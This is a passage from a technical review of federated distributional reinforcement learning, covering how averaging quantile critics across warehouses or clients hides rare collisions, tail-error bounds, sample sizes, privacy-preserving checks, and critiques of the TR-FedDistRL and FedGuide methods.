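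Each client has to run these tests on its own returns. If the three warehouses pooled theirs, 3.3% of the pool would be −90, and the mixture average would match the pool while being wrong at every site. Pooling returns from different situations can similarly hide differences between them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained a trading program that improved CVaR by 2.5 points overall compared with the standard hedging rule in a test on market data from 2018 to 2023. CVaR improved by 17.9 points in volatile falling markets but worsened by 12.1 points in volatile rising ones.

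### Tail error in a single critic

Some of the gap between the averaged critic and the realised returns existed before the upload. In Groom and colleagues' frozen-policy test, C51, a categorical critic with 51 return values, was the most accurate, with a typical Wasserstein-2 distance of 12.2 from the simulated returns. Two quantile critics, CODAC and IQN, were next at 16.4 and 16.7. Flow critics, which turn a random number into a return through a series of small steps, did worse, with distances of 18.6 for FlowIQN, the paper's new method, and 54.2 for the older Value Flows.

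These distances cover the whole distribution, but they also limit the error in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a method for learning under safety constraints, bounds the CVaR error by the critic's mean squared quantile error $\delta^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of this kind:

$$\big|\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar Q)-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big|\le\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\big|\bar Q(u)-G(u)\big|\,du\le\frac{\delta}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

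Here $G(u)$ is the true return at probability level $u$, and δ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. Even the best of the five critics has a distance of 12.2, so its CVaR at α = 5% could be wrong by up to 55. The error sometimes equals the bound. For the quantile average at the third warehouse, δ is 21.1, and the bound and the actual error in CVaR at α = 10% are both 66.7.

δ is unknown without realised returns. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses the training loss as a stand-in and treats a rapid fall in that loss as evidence that the critic is close to the true distribution. But in a federated system, the training targets may come from the averaged critic, so a client can reach a low loss and still have the wrong tail.

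Smaller experiments by Groom and colleagues show how an error in the shape of the return distribution changes decisions. They trained two versions of the same flow critic. FlowIQN sorts the random inputs and the target returns before pairing them, so low inputs always lead to low returns. The unsorted version pairs them at random and tends to blur modes together. On a task where the right choice depended on the 90th percentile of the return, FlowIQN chose correctly every time, while the unsorted version did so 12% of the time with two integration steps and 57% with 32. On a machine-replacement problem that rewarded a high CVaR at α = 10%, IQN and C51 reached −18.50 and FlowIQN reached −18.55. The unsorted version reached −20.08 because it learned the policy that is best for the expected return.

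FlowIQN has a weakness that resembles the federated problem. Each recorded transition has only one next state, so when the next state is random, the critic learns the average of the possible next states' quantile functions. Groom and colleagues note that this understates the spread. On the risky shortcut, the next state is either a collision, worth −90, or a clear aisle, worth 10. Averaging the two quantile functions with weights 0.1 and 0.9 gives a return of 0 with certainty, so the critic would lose all trace of the collision, even with one client and no server. The effect does not arise in the paper's offline benchmarks, which have deterministic dynamics, but it could in a warehouse with moving forklifts.

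The number of quantiles a critic outputs also limits how much of the tail a CVaR comparison can check. The trading program of Chen and colleagues uses critics with 99 quantile levels, from 1% to 99%. Only one level lies in the worst 1%, so the critic's CVaR at α = 1% equals its 1% quantile, and they did not train a separate program for that CVaR. If a loss of 100 occurs with probability 0.8% and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.4%, the critic's 1% output is −100, although the true CVaR at that level is −460. The CVaR gap between two such critics therefore does not measure differences in losses beyond their lowest output.

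Millard and colleagues use at least one of the critic's outputs to estimate CVaR, however small α is. With ten outputs and α = 1%, the estimate is the output at the 5% level, which misses a collision that has a 2% probability. The remedy is to compare realised returns with the critic's estimate at an α large enough to include several outputs, and to count disasters separately.

### How many episodes the tests need

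Suppose a client runs $n$ independent episodes and sees no collision. If the true collision probability is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is the highest rate that the client can't rule out with 95% confidence. After 200 episodes, the limit is 1.5%. Two hundred returns per probe pair, as in Groom and colleagues, would therefore often miss a disaster with a probability of 1%: the chance of seeing none is 13%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a client needs about 3,000 episodes without a collision.

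Comparing two rates takes more. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes for each policy. As an example, Millard and colleagues report catastrophe rates of 2.40% and 1.72% for two of their methods in a grid world. Telling two policies with these rates apart takes about 6,800 episodes each. The figure is sensitive to rounding, and with 1.7% instead of 1.72% it drops to about 6,400. It also concerns two particular trained policies. To conclude that one training method is safer than another, an experimenter has to repeat the training as well, since policies from the same method differ.

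A wrong severity can be much cheaper to find than a wrong frequency. At the third warehouse, a single return of −90 contradicts a critic whose worst prediction is −23.3, and 29 trips give a 95% chance of at least one collision. The mixture predicts −90 with a probability of 3.3%, so one collision proves nothing against it. Telling its 3.3% from the true 10% takes about 100 trips. (If severity varies from one collision to the next, a client needs many collisions to estimate the average severity, too.)

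These numbers are valid only if the episodes are independent. When a client records a return at every step of a trip, one collision can affect many of those returns. Chen and colleagues faced this problem because their 40-day test periods overlapped. Resampling the periods by their 1,386 start dates gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.8 points for the gain in CVaR. Resampling blocks of 63 trading days, which keeps neighbouring periods together, gave an interval of −2.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. All five training runs showed a gain, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty because they were tested on the same stretch of market history. For a warehouse, resampling whole shifts may be safer than resampling single trips.

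### Spending samples on the tail

Most complete episodes end normally and contribute little to an estimate of the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient method for simulators that can start from any chosen state. The method repeatedly samples what happens immediately after a particular state and action, rather than running whole episodes, and combines these samples into a return distribution using the recursive rule for returns. That leaves the choice of how many samples to take for each state-action pair.

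The calculation starts from another way of writing CVaR. If $q$ is the value at risk at level α, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(q-Z,0)\big].$$

For the third warehouse at α = 20%, $q$ is 10 and the expected shortfall below it is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so CVaR is 10 − 10/0.2 = −40. Small errors in the transition probabilities leave $q$ unchanged here and affect only the shortfall. Errors in a pair's transition probabilities therefore change the CVaR estimate only through the shortfall that follows from them. The method works as follows:

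1. A small pilot samples every pair equally often and produces a rough model.
2. The rough model shows how much each sampled outcome would move the CVaR estimate, summed over all the points in an episode where the pair can occur.
3. The standard deviation of these effects, $\sigma_g$ for pair $g$, is the pair's tail influence.
4. Each pair gets new samples in proportion to $\sigma_g$, plus a small equal share as insurance.
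5. The final estimate uses only the new samples.

If pair $g$ gets $n_g$ samples, the squared error of the estimate is about $\sum_g\sigma_g^2/n_g$. Allocating samples in proportion to $\sigma_g$ minimizes this sum. A pair may have no tail influence even if robots visit it constantly. In one of the paper's constructions, ten pairs are equally common and have rewards with the same mean and variance, but only one of them affects the worst 10% of returns. Giving that pair nearly all the samples cuts the squared error to a tenth of what equal sampling gives.

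Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff. With the same number of simulated steps, its squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes and 41% lower than when samples went to the most visited pairs. On an inventory problem, its error was about 70% lower than with complete episodes. The method needed a quarter to a half as many steps as complete episodes to reach the same accuracy.

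Using the pilot made the error four to five times as large as with equal sampling when all ten pairs had the same tail influence. The pilot can also miss a rare disaster, so the method gives too few samples to the pair that causes it. This failure matters most for safety. In tests on workflows in which a language model reviews its own answers, the plain method did worse than equal sampling for two of six models. A safer version averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often each pair occurs. On the same workflows, its error was less than a tenth of that from equal sampling for all six models.

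Sometimes a tail-specific method is unnecessary. If returns below the maximum occur with a probability less than α, the worst fraction α contains all of them, and CVaR depends only on the mean and the maximum $x^\star$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{\mathbb E[Z]-(1-\alpha)\,x^\star}{\alpha}.$$

For the third warehouse at α = 20%, this again gives (0 − 0.8 × 10)/0.2 = −40. An evaluator can then choose samples to estimate the mean, which is easier.

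The method has not been tested in a federated system, but each client could use it locally if it has a simulator with a manageable number of states. The method would then measure the tail of the simulated return distribution. If the simulator gives collisions the wrong probability, more efficient sampling will not correct the estimate.

### When the server sees only the sum

A server that receives every client's critic can compare them directly, but many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload looks random, but the vectors cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the average.

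For the third warehouse's lowest quantile output, the server then obtains only the average, −23.3. It can't distinguish client values of 10, 10 and −90 from three values of −23.3. Without the separate values, it can't calculate the Wasserstein distance between a client and the average, find the client with the worst tail, or apply the median rule.

Each client has its own critic, the averaged critic and its own returns, so it can still run every test except the comparison between clients. The third client would find its CVaR gap of 66.7 without telling anyone. It could then keep its own critic, or report only whether it found a problem. Secure aggregation can add up these yes-or-no answers, so the server learns that one client in three has a problem but not which one.

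The server can recover some of the comparison between clients if each client also uploads a second vector containing the squares of its quantile outputs at the probe pairs, which lets the server compute their variance. For the lowest output in the example, the mean of the squares is (100 + 100 + 8,100)/3 = 2,767, and subtracting the squared mean of 544 gives a variance of 2,222. The standard deviation of 47 around a mean of −23.3 shows that the clients disagree strongly, but the server cannot tell from it which of them has the collisions.

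Clients could also send a histogram of realised returns at each probe pair. The server can sum the histograms to get the mixture average and read quantiles from it. In this example, it would show that 3.3% of returns are −90. The bins have to be wide enough to keep details private and extend low enough to include the worst returns.

Even a sum can expose a client if only one has had a collision. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that one client's participation can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller ε means more privacy. That guarantee also limits detection. Suppose an alarm goes off 5% of the time when all the warehouses are safe. With ε = 1, adding one dangerous warehouse can raise this to at most 5% × 2.72 = 13.6%. A better summary can't avoid this limit, because the guarantee rules out any result that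 clearly reveals one client's disaster. Clients can avoid the conflict between privacy and detection by testing locally and acting on the result themselves.

Conformal methods use held-out returns to correct a predicted quantile. To get a lower limit that 95% of returns should meet or exceed, a client computes the score $\bar Q(0.05)-G_j$ for each of $n$ held-out returns and sorts the scores in ascending order. It then subtracts from $\bar Q(0.05)$ the score whose rank is $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. If a new return comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it will be at or above the limit with a probability of at least 95%, however inaccurate the critic is. This guarantee requires at least 19 held-out returns, or 999 for a 99.9% limit, and no longer holds if the policy changes.

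Federated versions pool the scores of all clients, which a secure histogram makes possible. The guarantee then applies to a return from a randomly chosen client, so coverage can be lower at a particular client. In the pool, 96.7% of the scores are −33.3 and 3.3% are 66.7. With a large sample, the correction for a 95% limit is therefore −33.3, and the limit becomes −23.3 + 33.3 = 10. Pooled coverage is 96.7%, which meets the guarantee, but coverage at the third warehouse is only 90%, and the corrected limit no longer reflects the collisions there. If the third warehouse uses only its own scores, the correction is 66.7 and the limit is −90, which is correct. Even this local limit does not show how bad the returns beyond it are.

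Researchers have tried only parts of this toolkit in federated reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues compare clients on shared anchor states, but only for expected returns. They also define a "federation gap", the difference between the model a client gets back and the best approximation of the true expected returns that its features allow. The server needs only the average of the predictions, so secure aggregation could hide the individual ones. Millard and colleagues use distributional critics and a probe set, but they measure drift between rounds, not distance from realised returns. Neither study uses secure aggregation, private quantile summaries or conformal limits. The frozen-policy test and tail-influence sampling come from experiments without federation.

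## A local reference that protects the tail: the TR-FedDistRL study

Millard and colleagues, who named mean-smearing in March 2026, also propose a remedy. The server still averages critic parameters, but each client keeps a record of its own critic's recent predictions and uses it to limit how far the next round can move those predictions. They call the shared-critic setup FedDistRL, for federated distributional reinforcement learning. TR-FedDistRL adds the limit, which they call a trust region.

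### Shared quantile critics, local policies

In FedDistRL, each client trains a policy and a quantile critic but uploads only the critic. The server combines the critics by FedAvg, with weights that can depend on a client's computing budget or number of training steps. Because the server never averages the policies, it avoids combining one that swerves left with one that swerves right, which could produce a policy that crashes.

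The policies train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability. The critic influences the policy only through the advantage, to which FedDistRL adds a risk term:

$$\hat A=\hat A^{\text{mean}}+c\,\hat A^{\text{CVaR}}.$$

The first term uses the mean of the critic's outputs, the second uses their CVaR, and $c$ sets the strength of the risk aversion.

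This risk term can be weaker than it looks if the client computes it by generalized advantage estimation, which the paper suggests for the mean term. With λ = 1, that method compares actions only by the rewards the client receives, so the CVaR term adds no risk aversion. In the first shortcut example, the return is 10 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, so the CVaR at α = 10% is −10. With λ = 0.95 and a discount factor close to 1, the shortcut's value in the risk term is 7.1 if the collision comes one step after the robot enters and 0.8 if it comes ten steps after. The long aisle is worth 8, so the robot still has a reason to avoid the shortcut, but a much smaller one than a CVaR of −10 would give it.

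### The trust region, step by step

The trust region works on the critic's outputs for one state and action at a time:

1. After each round, the client adds its critic's predictions to a buffer covering its last few rounds.
2. It computes the CVaR of each buffered prediction, $C_m$, and gives worse tails more weight: $v_m=e^{-\kappa C_m}/\sum_\ell e^{-\kappa C_\ell}$, where κ controls how strongly.
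3. At each quantile level $k$, it takes the weighted median of the buffered outputs. These medians form the reference $\bar q_k$, which is the Wasserstein-1 barycenter of the buffered distributions.
4. In the next round, an ordinary Bellman update proposes a new value $t_k$. The client moves only a fraction $s$ of the way from the reference to the proposal: $\tilde q_k=\bar q_k+s\,(t_k-\bar q_k)$.
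5. It then caps the remaining distance:

$$q_k^{+}=\bar q_k+\delta\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\,(\tilde q_k-\bar q_k)}{\delta}\Big).$$

The tanh function stays close to its input for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1, so the new output is always within δ of the reference. Upward and downward moves can have separate limits, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$. The slope β sets how strongly small moves affect the output.

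Suppose a robot at the third warehouse is one step before the shortcut. The correct lowest output there is −82, as calculated earlier. The critic has ten outputs and computes CVaR at α = 10%, so the CVaR is the lowest output. The buffer holds three rounds, whose lowest outputs rise from −82 to −55 to −19 because the client saw fewer collisions in the later rounds.

With κ = 0.02, the weights are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. The value −82 has more than half the weight, so it is the weighted median and becomes the reference. An unweighted median would have given −55. The client then receives the averaged critic, which predicts −23.3 for the shortcut, so the Bellman update would set the value to −22. With $s$ = 0.5, the shrink step reduces the move from 60 to 30 and gives −52. With $\delta^+$ = 10 and β = 1, the cap gives −82 + 10 tanh(3) = −72. The trust region therefore keeps most of the large predicted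 loss, whereas the averaged critic alone would have raised the value to −22.

If $\delta^-$ is 30, the client can move toward lower values faster. A proposal of −142 shrinks to −112, and the cap then gives −82 − 30 tanh(1) = −105.

The same limits also slow correct increases in the lowest output. Suppose the warehouse removes the forklifts, so the correct lowest output rises to 8. If all three buffered values are −82 and κ is large, the reference stays at −82 until the last of them leaves the buffer. The lowest output can therefore rise by at most 10 every three rounds, and takes more than 25 rounds to reach 8.

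The reference is also sensitive to κ. In the example, a κ below about 0.016 gives −82 less than half the weight, so the reference jumps to −55. At κ = 1, −82 has about 500 billion times the weight of −55. At every quantile level, including the high ones, the reference then matches the buffered critic with the worst tail. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying κ by ten, so a κ that works for one reward scale can fail for another.

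### What the stability theorem bounds

The theorem concerns the distance $e_n$ between the client's critic and its reference in round $n$, measured as the largest Wasserstein distance over a probe set. It states that

$$e_{n+1}\le s\beta\,(\gamma e_n+\varepsilon_n+\xi_n)+r_n+\eta_n ,$$

where β is now the largest slope over the quantile levels. The four other terms are disturbances:

- $\varepsilon_n$ is how much an exact Bellman update would change the reference.
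- $\xi_n$ is the error in the client's actual Bellman update, for instance from limited data.
- $r_n$ is how far the reference moves between rounds.
- $\eta_n$ is how far the trained critic ends up from the outputs that the trust region prescribes.

The proof splits the new distance into three parts by the triangle inequality: from the trained critic to the prescribed outputs, from there to the old reference, and from the old reference to the new one. The shrink step and the slope scale down the middle part. If the disturbances together add at most $\bar d$ per round and $\rho=s\beta\gamma$ is below 1, then

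$$e_n\le\rho^n e_0+\frac{\bar d}{1-\rho}.$$

With $s$ = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, ρ is 0.45. If $\bar d$ is 2, the critic ends up within about 3.6 of its reference.

A critic can be close to its reference and still be wrong about the tail. If the third warehouse's reference always predicts a return of 10, a critic that also always predicts 10 is at distance zero from it. The theorem would connect the critic to the true distribution only if $\varepsilon_n$ were small, because a reference that an exact Bellman update barely changes must be close to the true distribution. The method doesn't ensure that $\varepsilon_n$ is small, and the study doesn't measure it.

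The bound also has no separate term for the server's averaging. If averaging moves the client's critic by a Wasserstein distance of up to $a_n$ before the Bellman update, the right-hand side needs an extra $s\beta\gamma a_n$. At the shortcut in the third warehouse, $a_n$ is 6.7, which adds 3.0 to the bound in the example above. The cap still holds after averaging because the client applies it last. The paper cites a lemma for the cap without stating it, but the formula implies that, apart from training error, no output can end further from the reference than the larger of $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$.

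One of the theorem's assumptions is false in general. It requires that a Bellman update, followed by the reduction to a fixed number of quantiles, shrinks the Wasserstein-1 distance between any two critics to at most γ times its previous value. Millard and colleagues cite Dabney and colleagues, who prove this only for the Wasserstein-∞ distance, the largest gap between two quantile functions. For Wasserstein-1, Dabney and colleagues give a counterexample with two-output critics.

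In the counterexample, a state leads to a first end state with probability 2/3 and a second with probability 1/3. One critic predicts 0 or 2 for the first end state and 3 or 5 for the second. The other predicts 1 or 2 and 4 or 5. In each end state the critics are 0.5 apart. After the update, the starting state has outputs of 0 and 3 under one critic and 1 and 4 under the other, a distance of 1. (The example has no discounting. With γ = 0.9 the distance would be 0.9, when the assumption allows at most 0.45.)

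Replacing Wasserstein-1 with Wasserstein-∞ throughout seems to repair the proof, because the shrink step and the cap act on each output separately. The result would also be more informative about the tail, because it would bound the error of every output relative to the reference. But the probe set must then contain every state and action that can follow from its members. Otherwise, two critics can match on the whole probe set but differ on the states and actions that follow, and one update can then make them differ on the probe set too.

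### The bandit demonstration

The study examines mean-smearing directly only in its bandit experiment. Several clients with multimodal rewards train quantile critics, and three plots show the critics combined by parameter averaging, by an unweighted Wasserstein-1 barycenter, and by a barycenter that gives more weight to clients with worse CVaR.

The main text says that averaging introduced modes that no client had in the first plot, while the plot's caption says that averaging can smear modes together. Quantile averaging can do either, and both descriptions say that the tail lost weight. But the experiment provides no measured distance from the clients' true rewards, so it doesn't show how large the loss was.

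As explained earlier, the plots in effect compare a mean with a median, so they don't show that barycenters in general avoid the problem. The barycenters in the plots also combine distributions from different clients, whereas TR-FedDistRL uses a barycenter only to combine one client's predictions from different rounds, and its server still averages parameters. The bandit therefore illustrates the problem without testing the proposed solution.

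### The gridworld and highway experiments

The second experiment is a simulated warehouse on a 10 × 10 grid, where three robots have to deliver three objects and then reach their own goals. The six clients differ in their obstacles, goals, hazard zones, episode lengths and penalties, and in how often robots slip. In each episode, one cell of the hazard zone is active, and a robot that enters it has a small probability of causing a catastrophe. The reward formula includes only bonuses for deliveries and for finishing, although the list of differences between clients also includes step costs and catastrophe penalties.

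The third experiment uses a highway-driving simulator with continuous controls. Its five clients differ in traffic density, number of vehicles, target speed and the range of speeds that earn a reward. The safety measure here is the share of episodes with at least one accident.

Both experiments compare four methods: local training without a server, FedAvg applied to the critics, FedAvg with the CVaR term in the advantage, and FedAvg with both the CVaR term and the trust region. The table gives means and standard deviations over 30 random seeds.

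| Method | Gridworld return | Output drift | Catastrophe rate | Highway return | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 483 ± 128 | 113 ± 28 | 0.0323 ± 0.0076 | 23.2 ± 4.8 | 0.811 ± 0.063 |
| FedAvg | 555 ± 96 | 160 ± 19 | 0.0240 ± 0.0054 | 27.8 ± 4.2 | 0.736 ± 0.068 |
| FedAvg + CVaR | 545 ± 74 | 152 ± 17 | 0.0203 ± 0.0037 | 30.2 ± 4.0 | 0.678 ± 0.066 |
| FedAvg + CVaR + trust region | 436 ± 54 | 98 ± 12 | 0.0172 ± 0.0032 | 31.2 ± 3.9 | 0.653 ± 0.066 |

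Plain averaging was safer than local training in both environments and accounted for about half of the total improvement in safety between the first row and the last. On these measures, the clients gained more from each other's experience than they lost through any damage averaging did to the critics' tails.

In the gridworld, the trust region lowered the catastrophe rate from 0.0203 to 0.0172, a drop of about 3.5 standard errors if the seeds are independent. But it also lowered the return by 20%, to 21% below plain FedAvg and slightly below local training. Millard and colleagues explain that catastrophes are so unlikely that a policy can earn more by taking the risk. This is plausible, and a company might well accept a lower return for fewer catastrophes. Yet adding the CVaR term alone cut the catastrophe rate by 15% compared with FedAvg, with almost no loss of return.

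The trust region's result may simply reflect the robots doing less work. Dividing the catastrophe rate by the return gives 4.3 catastrophes per 100,000 units of return for FedAvg, 3.7 with the CVaR term, and 3.9 with both the CVaR term and the trust region. By this measure, adding the trust region to the CVaR term made the robots no safer per unit of work. The measure is crude, because return is an imperfect stand-in for work, especially if it includes penalties. Counting deliveries and entries into the hazard zone would show whether the robots had found safer routes or just become less active.

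On the highway, the trust region came with a slightly higher return and a lower accident rate, but both differences could be chance. The accident rate fell by 0.025, or about 1.5 standard errors, and the return rose by about one standard error. An experiment would need roughly 110 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.025 in the accident rate. If the methods shared their seeds, a paired comparison could be more precise, but it can't be computed from the published means and standard deviations. The evidence for the CVaR term is stronger, since it lowered the accident rate by 0.058, or more than three standard errors.

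The highway is also a poor test of rare disasters. Millard and colleagues describe its safety violations as "rare but high-impact events", but even the best method had an accident in 65% of episodes. When accidents are the usual outcome, an expected-value critic already learns that they lower the return. The gridworld, with catastrophes in 2% to 3% of episodes, is closer to the problem the method should solve. There, a quantile critic needs at least 25 outputs to represent a catastrophe that has a 2% probability.

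The study presents results for individual clients in charts, not tables. The gridworld charts show how each client's catastrophe rate changed relative to local training, and Millard and colleagues report that the safety gains persist across clients. On the highway, they report that the trust region had the lowest accident rate at every client. These results matter because the average can improve while one client becomes more dangerous. Without the underlying numbers, though, it is hard to tell how certain the gains are at any one client.

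### Output drift and the missing comparisons

Output drift, the change in a critic's predictions between rounds, was 39% lower with the trust region than with FedAvg. This confirms that the trust region works as designed, keeping predictions near their recent values. But drift is a weak guide to safety, since FedAvg had 41% more drift than local training and 26% fewer catastrophes. The probe set used to measure drift consisted of random states gathered early in training, so it may contain few states near the hazard zone. For the highway, the study instead measures changes in the policy and reports consistent reductions without giving figures.

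Neither of the two larger experiments compares the critics' predicted tails with realised returns, so the lower catastrophe rates could have several causes. The trust region may have preserved the tails, as intended. It may also have steadied policy training by slowing changes in the critic, or made the critics too pessimistic. A frozen-policy test would distinguish preserved tails from excessive pessimism.

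The study also tests only four of the eight possible combinations of federation, the CVaR term and the trust region, each of which can be on or off. No client trains locally with the CVaR term, so we don't know how much of the benefit of federation would remain if local training were also risk-averse. We also don't know whether the trust region works by itself, because no method uses it without the CVaR term.

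Another useful test would keep each client close to a simpler reference, such as its own critic from the previous round or an unweighted median of the buffer. If either worked as well as the CVaR-weighted one, the weights would be unnecessary. The code is public, so other researchers could run these comparisons.

### Can the reference inherit the averaging error?

The buffer contains only the client's own critics, but each began its round as the averaged critic. If the client relearns its true tail before the round ends, the buffer stores a good prediction. Otherwise it stores some of the distortion. The consequences depend on the client, and we can work them out for the three warehouses using the settings from the earlier example ($s$ = 0.5, $\delta^+$ = 10, $\delta^-$ = 30 and β = 1).

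The reference helps most at a client that has already learned about a disaster. In the earlier calculation of forgetting, the third warehouse's lowest output for the shortcut rose from −90 to −23.3 and then to −1.1 when the client saw no further collisions. With a strongly weighted buffer of three rounds, that output stays below −80 for the first three rounds without a collision and below −70 for the next three. It still rises, but slowly enough for the client to see another collision first.

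A client that has not yet had a collision gets no such protection, because the third warehouse does not share its reference. Suppose a fourth warehouse with the same risky shortcut joins and receives the averaged prediction of −23.3. If its buffer fills with −23.3, that becomes its reference. When collisions do occur and the data supports −90, the trust region lets the output fall only to about −47 in that round and −66 in the next, which slows the correction of an error that averaging caused.

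At the safe warehouses, the distorted predictions get the larger weights. Suppose a safe client's buffer contains lowest outputs of 10, 10 and −23.3, the last from a round in which the client had not yet unlearned the averaged value. For any κ above 0.021, the entry at −23.3 has more than half the weight and becomes the reference. Such entries may be common because quantile regression corrects them slowly. At the 5% level, a return above the prediction moves the output only a nineteenth as much as a return below it. With such a low reference, the client would avoid a safe shortcut. This could contribute to the lower return in the gridworld, though the study provides no way to check.

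A median normally protects against a few bad entries. In *Wasserstein medians*, Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023) prove that moving the Wasserstein-1 barycenter arbitrarily far requires corrupting entries with about half of the total weight. (They call it a Wasserstein median and reserve "barycenter" for the version with squared distances.) But their theorem assumes fixed weights, whereas TR-FedDistRL gives more weight to entries with worse tails. If one unstable round produces an entry with a lowest output of −1,000, that entry gets nearly all the weight at κ = 0.02 and determines the reference alone. Overly optimistic entries get less weight, so the protection fails only against overly pessimistic ones.

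A client could reduce these problems by storing a prediction in the buffer only if it has enough recent returns from similar states and the predicted tail matches them. It could also normalise the CVaR values before computing weights, so that κ has the same meaning at every reward scale. These suggestions follow from the calculations above, and nobody has tested them with this method.

### Stated limitations and later work

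Millard and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the effects of parameter averaging but does not remove its structural limits. Their baselines do not include newer federated methods or personalization methods, which give each client its own version of a model. The theory covers the critic's stability during evaluation but not whether the critic and policy converge together, and the experiments cover few environments and safety measures. They suggest extending the theory to changing policies, building better references for conditions that change over time, and combining clients' predicted distributions directly.

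Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply by October 2026. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of Wasserstein distances and related tools, and its reference list was last updated in September 2026. It cites a different paper by Millard and Baheri, on inferring rewards from behaviour in a federated system, but not the TR-FedDistRL paper. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence about the method's merit.

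*FedCritic* (2026), a method for allocating radio resources among mobile base stations, also shares critics and keeps policies local. Neighbouring stations exchange critic parameters without a central server, and a theorem shows that the critics converge towards agreement when the policies are fixed. TR-FedDistRL limits such agreement because critics at different sites can agree on a prediction that is wrong for one of the sites.

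*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) takes the opposite approach for robot navigation, averaging policies and keeping critics local. When trained without a server, policies trained only in empty spaces reached their goal in 86% of episodes there but never in a grid of obstacles, which shows what a client may lose by not sharing its policy.

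## Other ways to combine clients without one plain average

TR-FedDistRL keeps the server's plain average and limits its effects at each client. Other methods change how clients are combined. Some keep several models and mix their outputs, some share only part of each model, and some give certain clients more influence. Most of them aim to improve average performance or help the worst-off client, so we have to infer from their formulas whether they preserve information about rare disasters.

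### Several models of behaviour

FedGuide, He and Joshi's method, shares models of how robots behave and keeps the policies local. Each client first trains a diffusion model on recorded states and actions. The model learns to remove random noise from an action in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into an action typical of the data. It can represent swerving left and swerving right as separate possibilities. However, it learns only how often actions occur, so it has no information about their returns.

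The server keeps several such models, called experts. One round goes like this:

1. Each client uploads the head of its diffusion model, the part that the clients share.
2. The server calculates a cost $C_{im}$ for every client $i$ and expert $m$, which measures how much their models differ.
3. The server assigns clients to experts at the lowest total cost. A client can split its weight between experts.
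4. Each expert's new parameters are the weighted mean of the parameters of the clients assigned to it.
5. Each client receives a mixture of the experts, weighted by its own assignments.
6. The client trains its own policy, with a penalty that keeps it close to this mixture.

Step 3 is an optimal transport problem. With $N$ clients and $M$ experts, the server chooses the weights $Y_{im}$ that minimise

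$$\sum_{i,m}Y_{im}C_{im}+\eta\sum_{i,m}Y_{im}\log Y_{im},$$

where each client's weights must sum to $1/N$ and each expert's to $1/M$. A larger η spreads each client over more experts.

Step 5 is a mixture average, so experts that behave differently stay separate. Step 4 is still plain parameter averaging, and the requirement that every expert receive the same total weight can force dissimilar clients into the same expert. Suppose seven clients steer around the pillar at −1 (left) and one at +1 (right), and the server has two experts. Each expert must receive four clients' worth of weight, so the expert that receives the right-steering client also receives three clients' worth of weight from those that steer left. If averaging the heads averages the steering, this expert steers at −0.5, the edge of the pillar.

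With as many experts as clients, the usual setting in the experiments, each expert can hold a single client's model. But a strict one-to-one assignment would return each client's own model, so the clients would share nothing. FedGuide therefore has to mix the models enough for clients to learn from each other, but not so much that their differences blur. In the test with ten manipulation tasks and eight experts, no client can supply more than 80% of any expert (1/10 divided by 1/8), so at least 20% of each expert comes from other tasks.

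The penalty in step 6 can also bring back the pillar problem. It is the average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ over actions $a$ drawn from the mixture. Among Gaussian policies, the one that minimises the penalty has the same mean and variance as the mixture. If the mixture is half left swerves and half right swerves, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each side, that policy steers at 0 with a standard deviation of 1.02 and hits the pillar on 38% of trips. Even if 90% of the mixture is on the client's own side, the policy hits the pillar on 30% of trips. The rewards push the policy away from the pillar, and the experiments phase the penalty out, so any harm should be temporary.

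### FedGuide's bandit and robot results

In He and Joshi's bandit, an action is a point in the plane, and four equal reward peaks lie on a circle of radius 1. Each of the four clients starts with 1,000 recorded actions from a 120° sector around one peak. Under FedAvg, all clients ended at the same peak, while FedGuide's clients found all four.

The result shows that FedGuide can preserve different habits, but FedAvg may not have lost any return, because He and Joshi's reward function gives every peak the same value for every client. The combined behaviour model also covered the whole ring rather than four separate peaks, even though the reward halfway between two neighbouring peaks is below 0.001, compared with 1 at a peak. The clients' own reward-driven training therefore had to separate high-reward actions from those that were merely common.

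A further test added a fifth client whose best action was at the centre of the circle, but the experts were not trained on its data. The mixture this client received still produced actions on the ring, not at the centre. FedGuide can only recombine behaviour that the experts already contain.

The robot experiments covered a simulated arm, three walking or running robots and ten manipulation tasks, and ran for 100 rounds with five random seeds. Clients differed in properties such as goals, mass, friction and reward preferences. FedGuide and its variants generally earned higher average returns than four baselines that share a policy. In the harder version of the arm task, FedAvg's return fell to about −1,000, while the FedGuide variants reached about 100. A version of Jin and colleagues' method did best on the harder hopping task. FedGuide had the best final return on the ten manipulation tasks,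 but its return rose only from 767 to 939.

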